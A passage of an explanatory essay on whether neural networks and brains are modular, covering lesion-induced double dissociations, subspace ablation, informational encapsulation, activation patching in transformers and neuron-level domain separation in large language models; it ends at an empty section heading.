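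Bullinaria accepts this explanation and thinks the only disagreement is over whether to call the two damaged places "modules". They might qualify in Carruthers's weakest sense, as dissociable functional components. But neither is specialized for abstract or concrete words. The network gets all its information about what is on the page through the letter connections, so removing all of them would leave it unable to read any words. Partial damage can thus be selective even when complete removal would not be. This is a problem for module pruning, because Ngo wants to remove a whole part.

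Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, looked for the same effect in a simpler network. Its 51 letter units connect directly to 113 meaning units, which also connect to one another. They trained ten such networks, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. Damage to the connections among meaning units nearly always hurt concrete words more. Damage to the connections between letter and meaning units usually hurt abstract words more, but in some copies it hurt concrete words more.

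Malharin and colleagues count the mixed result as a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they counted any copy that did worse on one kind of word, however small the difference. With 100 randomly damaged copies, a few could easily do worse on the unexpected kind by chance. Their other result, the consistent harm to concrete words, is better evidence and suggests that even a very simple network can divide its work partly by kind of word.

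Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, explain double dissociations by chance alone. Their network has 130 input units, 200 intermediate units and 160 output units. It takes the sounds of an English noun or verb and produces the plural or the past tense. Some words are regular ("house", "houses") and others are irregular ("mouse", "mice"). Psychologists have long argued over whether the brain handles the two kinds separately, partly because some patients do worse with regular words and others do worse with irregular ones.

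Juola and Plunkett damaged one trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3% of its connections. Scores on each class of word formed a skewed bell curve, with most damaged networks near the middle. A network's score on one class only partly predicted its score on another, so some lesions ruined irregular nouns and largely spared regular verbs, while others did the opposite. Neurologists see many patients but write up the unusual ones, so published double dissociations could come from the two ends of such a curve.

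The network's evidence is stronger for some pairs of word classes than for others. Juola and Plunkett acknowledge that few lesions badly damaged regular verbs while sparing irregular ones, although that is half of the dissociation psychologists care most about. Chance also has a large effect when a class is small. There were only 26 irregular nouns, and the undamaged network got 20 of them right, so each of those 20 counted for 5% of the normal score.

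### How rare are accidental dissociations?

Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow later repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and Davies uses their figures to reply. They damaged a similar network 13,720 times, removing 1% of its connections each time. Their strictest definition required a network to keep at least 95% of its normal performance on one class of verb and fall to 50% or less on the other. In 126 cases, the network kept its performance on regular verbs but not on irregular verbs, and in one case the reverse happened.

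If we pick two of these damaged networks at random, the chance that they form a double dissociation is

2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720) ≈ 0.0000013,

or about 1.3 in a million, which is Davies's estimate. Davies then applies Bayes' theorem:

odds on two routes after the evidence = odds before × Pr(pair | two routes) / Pr(pair | one route).

A double dissociation supports separate routes if damaged two-route networks produce such pairs more often than 1.3 times in a million. That seems likely, but Davies had no figure for two-route networks. Even if the evidence made two routes more likely, they could still be improbable if there were other good reasons to favor one route.

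This reply is weaker if researchers look for striking patients, because the chance for a random pair no longer applies. Anyone who could examine all 13,720 damaged networks would find a double dissociation. Comparing how often each half of the pattern occurs is more helpful. In the single-route network, one half was 126 times as common as the other, whereas separate routes give no reason to expect such an imbalance. Plunkett and Bandelow also accept that a double dissociation is stronger evidence for separate mechanisms when the two patients' lesions don't overlap. Teuber's original requirement about place was therefore useful even for conclusions about the mind.

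Bullinaria replies that many accidental dissociations happen only because the networks are small. In a small network, one connection can contribute more to an output unit than all the others combined, so losing it can change some answers and leave others alone. In Bullinaria's simulations, such large contributions were common with 30 intermediate units and rare with 100. As networks grow, damage stops producing dissociations in which regular items suffer most, and only the tendency for irregular items to fail first remains. Avoiding these accidental dissociations may take tens or even hundreds of times as many intermediate units as the task requires. Bullinaria did not test Juola and Plunkett's network, so we don't know whether their result would survive in a larger one.

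Bullinaria also found an exception, in which a network with plenty of spare units could show a full double dissociation if irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones, but only for certain amounts and types of damage. This imbalance looks contrived, though Bullinaria notes that real languages have a similar one, since irregular words tend to die out unless people use them often. *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* (McClelland and Lupyan, 2003) also describes contrasting problems in a single network that inflects verbs, depending on what has gone wrong with it. Chater, who worked with Bullinaria on the original simulations, concludes that there is no general rule for inferring structure from double dissociations, and that each case needs its own assessment.

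Chance is easier to rule out in artificial networks than in patients, because researchers can repeat the same ablation on fresh examples and compare it with random damage, as Hod and colleagues did. The dissociation in Plaut's network is systematic, so it would pass those checks, but it would still not show that the network has a separate part for each kind of word.

### Parts that damage cannot separate

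A network can also have distinct parts that do not dissociate. Bergeron's example is Coltheart and colleagues' computer model of reading aloud. It has letter units, which identify letters, and a lexicon with an entry for each word in its vocabulary. A printed word partly activates several letters, and these activate the words that contain them. The words then send signals back, strengthening their own letters and suppressing the others. This feedback explains why people identify a letter more easily when it is part of a word.

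Because of the feedback, damage to either part impairs the other. The letter units make more mistakes without feedback from the lexicon, and the lexicon loses its input when the letter units are damaged. The two are therefore not dissociable, but they are functionally independent in Bergeron's sense, because each could perform its usual function if something else supplied the missing signals.

Functional independence is also stricter than dissociability in one way. Face recognition and object recognition are dissociable but not functionally independent, because shutting down everything object recognition uses would include the early stages of vision, which face recognition also needs. Neither property implies the other, so the absence of a double dissociation doesn't show that a network has no parts.

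Replacing the signals that a damaged part of a brain would have sent is mostly a thought experiment. In an artificial network, researchers could record what one component normally sends to another, switch the first component off, and feed the recording to the second. If the second component then worked normally, they could study it separately, even though removing either component from the running system would harm the other.

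### Separate functions in shared units

Plaut's network dissociates even though it has no separate part for each task, while the parts in Coltheart's model do not dissociate. Saha and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which functions are separable but do not have their own units. They represent a network's state as a list of activities, h, and look for a table of numbers, Q, that converts it into a new list, z = Qh, with one block for function A, one for function B, and a residual block for everything else.

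The paper's three levels of modularity differ in the transformations allowed for Q. At the unit level, Q can only sort the units into blocks. At the orthogonal level, it can rotate the axes while keeping them at right angles, so that each new coordinate mixes many units. At the linear level, it can also stretch and slant the axes, up to a limit, as long as the change is reversible. The levels are nested because every sorting is a rotation and every rotation is a linear map.

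The sum and difference in the earlier two-unit example are at right angles, so a rotation separates them. If one task instead reads the activity a and another reads a + b, no rotation separates them cleanly, but a linear map can use a and a + b as its coordinates. To erase the first and keep the second, it sets a to zero and gives b the old value of a + b. This rewrites a unit that the second task uses, which is quite different from an injury.

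Saha and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks with over 95% accuracy. They compared two tasks that have no computation in common. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. To learn Q, they recorded the network's activity during both tasks and trained Q together with two simple readouts. Block A had to contain enough information to produce the right answers for task A, and block B for task B. They periodically checked a rough measure of selective damage and kept the version of Q that scored best.

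For the ablation itself, they ran the whole network on 500 new trials of each task. At every time step they converted the activity with Q, set one block to zero, converted it back and let the network continue. They scored the result with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss, 0).

An intended loss is the drop in accuracy on the task that an ablation targets, and an unintended loss is the drop in accuracy on the other task. An index of 0 means no double dissociation, and its maximum is 1.

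The results depended on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. The softplus function's output is always positive and keeps growing with the input, while tanh's levels off at −1 and 1.

| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, and disabling those units was enough to produce a clear dissociation. In the tanh networks, only 30% of units did, and earlier researchers had concluded that such networks lack modular structure. Disabling the most specialized units there impaired the other task so much that the index was zero. A learned search for a better grouping of units raised it only to 0.08. The functions became separable only when the blocks could mix units.

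A second kind of network needed the full linear map. It saw moving colored stimuli and had to report either the motion or the color, depending on a signal. Sorting and rotation both gave an index near zero. These are the average accuracies after ablation with a linear map:

| What the researchers erased | Motion | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
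| Residual block | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger unintended loss is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28. The highest possible index is about 0.37, because guessing gives 50% and so no task could lose more than about 37 points. But erasing the residual block lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points. The motion and color blocks are therefore the separable parts of two functions that also share machinery or information, which is all we should expect from Coltheart's conclusion.

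### Does the map find the separation or create it?

A sufficiently flexible map might create a separation that the network lacks. If two tasks each had their own simple readout, a linear map could nearly always separate them, as it did with a and a + b, so success would be little evidence that the network has separate parts. The recurrent networks are a harder test because both tasks use the same output units, and the network continues to compute with its own connections after each erasure.

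The most informative of Saha and colleagues' controls used pairs of overlapping tasks, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. For such pairs, the index never rose much above 0.05, even when the researchers took the best result across all settings of the linear map. This also counts against a simpler explanation of the main result, that erasing a block might just delete the separate input that specifies the task. The overlapping tasks have separate cues as well, yet erasing a block did not disrupt one task without disrupting the other.

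In the motion and color networks, the learned maps averaged 0.261 in this test. Random maps with the same amount of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone produced the dissociations, but they don't show that separable subspaces are common. In the multitask networks, the only pair of tasks that dissociated was the one Saha and colleagues had picked because the two tasks share no computation.

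The evidence from larger models is different. Saha and colleagues trained Q for image models on photographs redrawn in many artistic styles, so that one block captured an image's content and the other its style. They retrieved each image's nearest neighbors within a block and counted how many had the same content or style. In one model, Swin-Base, neighbors in the style block shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbors in the content block did. When Q could only sort units, the ratio was 1.1. Results were similar for grammar and meaning in three small language models, where sorting did much worse than rotations or linear maps. ResNet image models were an exception, because neither block retrieved style well.

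According to the paper's abstract, these functions "dissociate under subspace ablation", but the tests on image and language models used only retrieval. Retrieval shows that a block contains information, not that the model would lose an ability without it. For example, Saha and colleagues found single directions in the activity of the motion and color networks that predicted the strength of the motion or color well, but erasing one of those directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They call behavioral tests the natural next step for the larger models.

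The evidence for modular subspaces therefore comes from the ablations in recurrent networks, which also weaken the inference from separate functions to separate locations or wiring. In the tanh networks, the two functions are partly separable, but neither has units of its own that could lie together or form a densely connected group. A stroke kills neurons, so in a brain organized this way it would harm both functions and hide the separation. Module pruning has the same limitation because it removes whole units. To use the separation, an engineer would have to erase a subspace every time the network ran, and finding that subspace would require examples labeled with the right answers for each function.

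## Is a part that can be damaged separately also cut off from outside information?

Ngo's plan to delete parts doesn't require encapsulation, but encapsulation is necessary for testing a part by itself and relying on the results when the whole system is running.

Suppose a component of an AI system converts drug doses from milligrams to milliliters, and engineers check it on 1,000 doses. If the component is encapsulated, those results will still hold once it is installed. But suppose it can consult 20 yes-or-no facts tracked by the rest of the system, such as whether the user is a doctor. Those facts have 2²⁰ possible combinations, so the engineers would need about a billion tests to check the same 1,000 doses under every combination.

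A double dissociation doesn't show that a component is encapsulated, because ablation tests whether a function needs some information, not whether that information can influence it. The light-and-tone network showed a clean double dissociation even though the light could bias its answers about tones. The same limit applies to the subspaces that Saha and colleagues erased. Erasing the motion block barely affected judgments of color, so those judgments don't need its contents. Testing whether motion can influence them would require replacing the block's contents with those from a different motion and checking whether the color judgments change.

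Encapsulation doesn't guarantee a double dissociation either. If one encapsulated component supplies another's only input, damage to the first stops both from working.

### What can speech perception draw on?

The Müller-Lyer illusion is the usual evidence for encapsulation, because knowing that the lines are equal doesn't correct it. But people's upbringing seems to affect how strongly they see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Western adults are more susceptible than adults from many other cultures, and that hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune. Similarly, a component of a trained network could be encapsulated whenever it runs, even though anything in the training data may have shaped it. Test results for such a component would hold only until the next round of training.

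In the McGurk effect, people watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and they hear "da". The philosopher Jesse Prinz takes this as evidence that hearing is not encapsulated, because vision changes what people hear. Fodor's defenders can reply that speech perception is a single system that takes in both sound and lip movements. That reply doesn't work for the double flash illusion, in which people are shown one flash with two beeps and report seeing two flashes, because no specialized system would plausibly take in both flashes and beeps.

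In phoneme restoration, researchers replace a speech sound with a cough, and listeners hear the missing sound anyway. If the missing sound is the "s" in "legislatures", the speech system could fill it in from its own vocabulary, since only one English word fits. But when the cough comes before "eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange. Both are English words, so vocabulary alone doesn't determine which one the listener hears. Information from the rest of the sentence seems to affect what people hear.

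Fodor's defenders could again say that this information belongs to the speech system, but each time they enlarge the system or its inputs, encapsulation becomes less useful for testing. If the dose converter's "inputs" include all 20 facts, the converter is encapsulated by definition, but the engineers still need a billion tests.

### Do beliefs alter perception?

In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl (2016) defend the narrower claim that beliefs, desires and other thoughts do not directly alter what people see. Philosophers call this cognitive impenetrability. Effects of one sense on another don't count against it. Firestone and Scholl point out that the beeps' effect on the number of flashes people see is involuntary and occurs within a tenth of a second, so the whole process may take place within perception. This claim would not be enough for the engineers, because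 a component could be unaffected by a system's beliefs and still be affected by other components.

Firestone and Scholl count more than 175 papers published since 1995 that report effects of thought on perception, and argue that none provides compelling evidence for such effects. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it farther away than people who had thrown a light one. But they may have judged it far because it was hard to hit. When later researchers asked people to report only how far away the target looked, the effect disappeared. Other effects work by changing the input to vision. Closing our eyes changes what we see, but it doesn't show that our wishes affect visual processing.

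Stokes and Bergeron (2015), in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, accept that memory, attention or judgment could explain many of the reported effects. They think a few cases can't be explained this way, especially experiments in which people adjust something while looking at it. In one, people adjusted the color of a picture until it looked gray. The object's usual color affected their settings for familiar things like the blue Smurf, but there was no evident effect for socks or golf balls.

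In another experiment, Levin and Banaji showed people a racially ambiguous face and asked them to match its lightness with a gray patch. On a 256-level scale, people set the patch about 16 levels too light when the face was labeled "White" and about half a level too dark when the same face was labeled "Black". Stokes and Bergeron argue that this can't just be a mistake in judgment, because people would then have seen that the face and the patch differed and still called them a match.

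Firestone and Scholl include the finding about faces among the effects they reject. Both sides are arguing about how best to explain what people report, so the dispute is hard to settle from behavior alone. Stokes and Bergeron limit their claim to vision as a whole, which they think is not encapsulated. They think small circuits, such as groups of feature-detecting cells in the primary visual cortex, probably are.

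### Expectations in the mouse's visual system

Recordings from mice provide some evidence about what information reaches early visual areas. The International Brain Laboratory (2025), a collaboration of 12 labs, recorded more than half a million neurons across 279 brain areas while mice made decisions. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of the animals' expectations in these data.

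On each trial, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the center. For 20 to 100 trials in a row, one side had an 80% chance of being correct. Then the favored side switched without warning. Sometimes the pattern had no contrast, so the mouse couldn't see it and could only guess from recent experience. The mice got 58.7% of these trials right, so they had learned something about which side was more likely.

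The researchers tried to read the expected side from neural activity just before the pattern was due to appear. They succeeded in 73 of 242 regions, including the primary visual cortex and the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. When they added a second kind of recording and applied a stricter statistical test, 58 regions remained, and these still spanned every level of processing.

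Eye position explained some of the signal in the two visual areas, perhaps because a mouse looks toward the side where it expects the pattern, which would change the input to its visual system. But the researchers could still read the rest of the expectation from neural activity there. The signal reflected the mouse's last five or six choices, even in the primary visual cortex, so it wasn't just a trace of the last image. Another analysis suggested that information about the expected side flows back from higher areas to early sensory ones.

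These results make it hard to maintain that early visual areas contain only information from the eyes. They don't show that a mouse's expectation changes what it sees, because the researchers read the information in these areas but did not disable or alter it. Findling and colleagues also acknowledge that some people might describe the signal in early sensory areas as attention. Firestone and Scholl argue that attention can change the input to vision without changing how vision works, and that pathways from higher to lower brain areas don't by themselves show that thoughts alter perception.

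Early sensory areas may also be open to some kinds of information but not others. In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) trained mice to tell tones apart while varying which answer earned the larger reward. The researchers could tell which sound had played from activity in the auditory cortex, regardless of which reward the mouse expected.

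### Does a weaker kind of encapsulation help?

Carruthers's wide-scope encapsulation requires only that some outside information be unavailable to the component, and that could be just one of the 20 facts. The engineers would still need more than 500 million tests, compared with 1,000 for a component with Fodor's narrow-scope encapsulation.

Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, uses a more demanding version, in which modules work independently of most of the information stored elsewhere. This could be useful to engineers. If the converter could use only three of the facts, they would need 8,000 tests. But they would have to know which three, and be sure that no other fact could affect the converter indirectly through those three.

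Carruthers also argues, there and in *Moderately Massive Modularity*, that encapsulation limits the information a module can consult while working, not the inputs it can receive. His example is a simple module for deciding what to do. It starts with the animal's strongest desire, say for water, and searches for a belief about what would lead to water. It then checks whether the animal can do that now and, if not, searches for a way to make it possible. Almost any belief could be an input, but the module can do very little with it. Carruthers thinks such a module could still be dissociable from other systems, but he concedes that human practical reasoning is nothing like this, because people can combine ideas from any subject in almost any way.

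Stokes and Bergeron object that modules that use information from one another explain double dissociations poorly. Suppose the systems for recognizing faces and objects both depend on information from elsewhere. Damage to those sources could leave one patient unable to recognize faces and another unable to recognize objects, even though both recognition systems were intact. Even a single system could produce this pattern if it needed one source for faces and another for objects. Encapsulated modules don't have this problem, as long as their inputs are intact.

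A further difficulty is that the more a system depends on others, the harder it is to damage them without impairing it. Suppose each of 20 components needs information from three others. Removing one component then directly impairs three others on average, and may also impair components that depend on those. Stokes and Bergeron claim that we shouldn't expect dissociability to be a general feature of a mind built from open systems. They don't rule out that some open systems can dissociate, since a component may have access to information it doesn't need.

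Unlike neuropsychologists, researchers who run ablations know exactly which units are disabled, but they still have to account for dependence between components.

### Fodor's argument about reasoning

Fodor's argument that reasoning is not modular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, runs roughly as follows:

1. The mind's central systems, which include those for reasoning, decide what a person believes.
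2. Deciding what to believe is "isotropic" and "Quinean". It is isotropic because anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant. It is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because how well supported a belief is depends partly on the person's beliefs as a whole, for example on how simple they are together.
3. An encapsulated system cannot carry out a process like that.
4. So an encapsulated system cannot decide what to believe.
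5. Modular systems are encapsulated.
6. So the central systems are not modular.

The support for the second premise comes from science, where Fodor says botany could in principle constrain astronomy if someone could think of a connection. Everyday reasoning can be similar. A detective looking for a stolen painting might find that the time of high tide matters, even though nobody could have listed tide tables in advance as relevant to art theft.

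Fodor drew two discouraging conclusions, the first about anatomy. If nearly every process can use nearly all the available information, there is little reason to expect each process to have its own place in the brain. In the extreme case, he wrote, "you might as well have a random net".

The second is about whether scientists can study such a system at all. Fodor argued that science needs nature to have "joints to carve it at", meaning simple subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do in place. Modules meet this condition, but central systems don't. Testing a component of an AI system by itself requires the same condition. If Fodor is right, the human mind is evidence against expecting general reasoning to divide into such subsystems.

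The argument also applies to AI more directly than most evidence from brains does, because it depends on what a system needs in order to decide what to believe, not on neurons or the resources that wiring takes. If any system must be able to draw on everything it knows to reason well about open-ended questions, a language model that reasons well about them will face the same problem.

One reply is that ordinary belief is less global than science. People deciding whether it is raining, for example, rarely consider everything they know. But according to the encyclopedia, Fodor only needs belief to be relatively global, which is hard to deny. Another reply is that a system can have access to a whole database while consulting only a small part of it on any occasion. That may explain how people reason quickly enough, but it doesn't make the system encapsulated, because nobody can say beforehand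 which part it will consult.

The most popular reply is to drop the fifth premise. Carruthers does this, as do Barrett and Kurzban, who argue in *Modularity in cognition* that modularity matters to evolutionary psychologists because of functional specialization. Reasoning could certainly be modular in these weaker senses, but that would not undermine Fodor's conclusion that it is not encapsulated, or his reason for doubting that its parts behave the same way in isolation.

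His conclusion about anatomy is easier to dispute. It relies on his conjecture that the brain's layout reflects limits on the flow of information. The light-and-tone network, however, has distinct groups without being encapsulated. Researchers have also identified the frontal and parietal network for demanding tasks, so a system that draws on many kinds of information may still have its own place in the brain. Stokes and Bergeron likewise think a system can have distinct functional parts without encapsulation, though those parts will often not be dissociable.

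Evidence from patients gives some support to Fodor's view that high-level thought is not modular. According to the encyclopedia, there is little neuropsychological evidence for modules of this kind. For example, people who have trouble reasoning about social exchanges also tend to have other social difficulties.

### What would encapsulation mean in a transformer?

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Researchers call this running representation the residual stream. Each component reads from it, computes something and adds the result:

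x_new = x + f(x),

where x is the running representation and f is the component. Attention components also read the representations of other tokens. Anything that one component writes is therefore available to later ones, unless something in between cancels it. In this respect a transformer looks more like Fodor's central systems than like a collection of sealed modules.

Still, a component may use little of the information available to it. In *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), a simple classifier could identify the subject of a text from activity in three language models with over 85% accuracy, although the study found no neurons dedicated to any one subject. This shows that the information is present, but not which components use it.

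To test whether a component is encapsulated, researchers first have to define its input. If the input is all of x, every component that reads only x passes, because its output depends only on x and its own weights. So researchers need to specify a job for the component and find the subspace of x that carries the information the job requires. For a component that makes verbs agree with their subjects, that subspace might consist of the directions that indicate whether the subject is singular or plural.

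They could then use activation patching. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes this as running a model on two inputs, replacing part of its activity on one with the corresponding activity from the other, and measuring the change in output. To test for encapsulation, researchers would keep the component's proper input and replace everything else:

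x_test = x₁ + (I − P)(x₂ − x₁).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the running representations for two different texts, P picks out the part of a representation that lies in the input subspace, and I − P picks out the rest. If the component is encapsulated, f(x_test) should be nearly the same as f(x₁) for many pairs of texts. As a check, the researchers should also swap only the part in the input subspace, which should change the output if they have identified that subspace correctly.

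Even a component that reads a single direction might not pass the test perfectly, because most transformers rescale x by its overall size before a component reads it. If x is (3, 4), its length is 5, and dividing by the length turns the first number into 0.6. If the 4 is changed to 0, the length becomes 3, and the same first number is rescaled to 1. In a real model, x has thousands of numbers, so changing any one of them would usually have a much smaller effect. The test should still allow for small differences in the output.

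*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses a closely related design. The researchers identified the four directions from which a speech model directly computes its scores for the answer options. They replaced the model's activity in those directions with activity from another input and recorded how often the answer changed. They did the same for four informative directions outside that set and, as a control, for four random directions. This tests whether outside information can affect a model's final answer. A test of encapsulation would apply the same kind of swap to a single component and examine that component's output.

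Researchers have also tested AI models on the Müller-Lyer illusion while varying what they tell the models. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, showed two Claude models new drawings of 25 illusions. When asked which line was actually longer, or a similar question about physical fact, the larger model, Sonnet 5.5, gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. But when told that the two Müller-Lyer lines were equal and asked which looked longer, it picked the line that the illusion makes look longer every time it named a line. Swapping the arrowheads also switched its choice.

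This resembles the human illusion, but Watanabe notes that the models may have learned how people describe such pictures. For five famous figures, the models gave the usual answer even when the drawing lacked the feature that causes the illusion. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), prompts that discouraged GPT-5 from relying on remembered illusions raised its accuracy on altered figures by 64 percentage points but lowered it on the originals by 84. Neither study tested whether any internal component was encapsulated.

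Engineers can also impose limits on information. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026) describes a system of four "cells" that work through a sequence of arithmetic instructions. Each cell can read only its own part of the instructions and gets information about the rest only through messages from other cells. The study reports that this restriction favored generalization to new combinations of instructions.

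If the messages count as inputs, each cell is encapsulated while it runs. But a message is two long lists of numbers, which could carry far more information than the intermediate result the next cell needs. Testing a cell by itself would therefore mean testing it on every kind of message it might receive. The four cells are encapsulated from one another, but they can't be modified separately because they share the same weights.

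## Do language models show the same modularity as the human brain?

Many of the networks in the experiments so far were small ones that researchers built for the purpose. Large language models allow a better comparison with brains because they do many of the things people use their brains for, and in most of them nobody decides which neurons do which job.

The most detailed claims about the brain concern language. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) report that the brain's language network responds selectively to language, that people need it to use language, and that its areas are strongly interconnected. They therefore claim modularity in both the functional and connectivity senses. Other neuroscientists have described a "multiple demand" network for arithmetic, logic and computer code, a "theory of mind" network for reasoning about other people's minds, and a network for intuitive physics.

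Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that language models divide these four kinds of work in the same way as the human brain.

### Finding the neurons for each task

Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning, 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. They tested six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters on these tasks. All six were released in 2024 or early 2025, so they are well behind today's strongest models. Unlike the Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, none of them had brain-like experts built in.

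Each task consists of minimal pairs, where two versions of a problem differ in one detail that changes the answer. For example, the next word should be "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table". In a physical pair, a flashlight shines on either charcoal or a steel blade, and the model has to predict whether the beam is absorbed or reflected. In a social pair, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model has to predict how Ali feels.

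The researchers then used attribution patching, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the choice between the two answers:

attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × ∂m/∂z

Here z is the neuron's activity at the end of the prompt, and m is the model's preference for the original's answer over the alternative's. The derivative ∂m/∂z is the change in that preference for each extra unit of activity. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each extra unit raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron whose activity differs between the two versions but has no effect on the answer has an attribution of zero.

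A neuron also scores zero if it is equally active for both versions, even if the model could not do the task without it. The method therefore finds the neurons that affect which answer the model gives, and these may be a small part of what the task requires. Two domains could share most of the neurons used to process a question and still appear to use different ones.

For each task, the researchers added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. They considered only neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Qwen2.5-32B has about 1.77 million of these, so they kept about 1,770 for each task.

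### What the neurons had in common

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In every model, overlap was higher within domains than between them, by a factor of 3.5 to 5.9. An algorithm sorted the tasks into four clusters by overlap alone, and the clusters matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

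If two lists are equally long, an overlap of 12.9% means that they share about 23% of their neurons, and an overlap of 3.0% means about 6%. Lists drawn at random from the whole network would share about 0.1%. So two tasks from the same domain mostly rely on different top neurons, while tasks from different domains share far more than chance would predict. The gap between overlap within domains and overlap across them also shrinks as the lists get longer. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across them.

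Han and colleagues then tested whether these neurons affect the model's accuracy. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and replaced the activity of only those neurons with what it would have been for the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

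The average of 25.9 is mostly a result about formal reasoning. With 20 tasks in that domain, it supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If we give the four domains equal weight, the average drop is about 19 points. These are the figures for each domain:

| Domain whose neurons the researchers altered | Usual accuracy | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
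| Language | 84% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 85% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 81% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 83% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language is the most clearly separate domain. Altering its neurons barely affected the other domains, and altering the other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points, so language and the other domains are doubly dissociated. The evidence for separation is weak for social reasoning. Altering its neurons hurt performance more within the domain than outside it, but the difference was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.07 and 0.15).

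### Could the wording of the tasks explain it?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so the neurons might be responding to the topic of the problems. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share a template of two worked examples followed by a question.

To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the clustering using four measures of how similar the prompts were. The measure that best matched the four domains compares the meanings of whole sentences. It scored 0.39, half the score for neuron overlap. Whether two prompts came from the same domain still predicted their neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for similarity of wording or meaning. But this effect was much smaller when they used the sentence measure (a coefficient of 0.14) than when they used the other three (0.38 to 0.47), so topic may account for part of the result.

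All four measures compare the prompts but not the answers. The answer to many formal tasks is a number, and the answer to many social tasks is a feeling, so some of the shared neurons might just promote one type of answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the formal tasks also include logical statements and the text output of short programs.

The second control was GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. It got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% to 9% of the time on the three kinds of reasoning. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time, and GPT-2 did worse because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

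Han and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on a model's ability to do the tasks. The GPT-2 control shows that the data and method don't produce four domains in every model. But attribution patching relies on a model responding differently to the two versions, and GPT-2 mostly didn't, so its lists for the reasoning tasks may be largely noise. A stronger control would be a model that detects the difference between the versions but can't infer what follows from it.

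### Impaired is not removed

In their supplement, Han and colleagues score the ablations by the same rule: a model must get both versions right, and guessing gives 25%. After the ablations, average accuracy was still roughly 64% on language tasks, 53% on formal reasoning, 65% on physical reasoning and 75% on social reasoning. The advantage over guessing fell by about half on formal reasoning and by about a seventh on social reasoning.

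Even these figures overstate the effect of removing the chosen neurons, because the replacement activity came from a problem with a different answer and so pushed the model toward a mistake. If those neurons had fully controlled the answer, accuracy would have fallen well below 25%.

Setting neurons to zero is closer to what Ngo proposes, and Han and colleagues tried this in Qwen2.5-32B. Scores within the targeted domain fell by 8.5 points for language (instead of 19.6), 6.2 for formal reasoning (32.9), 3.7 for physical reasoning (14.9), and 1.5 for social reasoning (5.6). The damage was still selective, since tasks in other domains lost less than one point, but the drops were small enough that the model still had each ability.

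This is partly because each ablation used a different task's list, which left most of the tested task's own top neurons unaltered. Altering more neurons does more damage but is less selective. Altering the top 5% with the original method reduced Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

The supplement also describes an attempt to disable a whole domain. The researchers averaged neuron scores over all the tasks in a domain, set the top 5% of neurons to zero, and asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes when its language neurons were disabled, and wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong when its physical reasoning neurons were disabled. The contrast is striking, but it comes from one question put to one model.

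### Which kind of modularity did they find?

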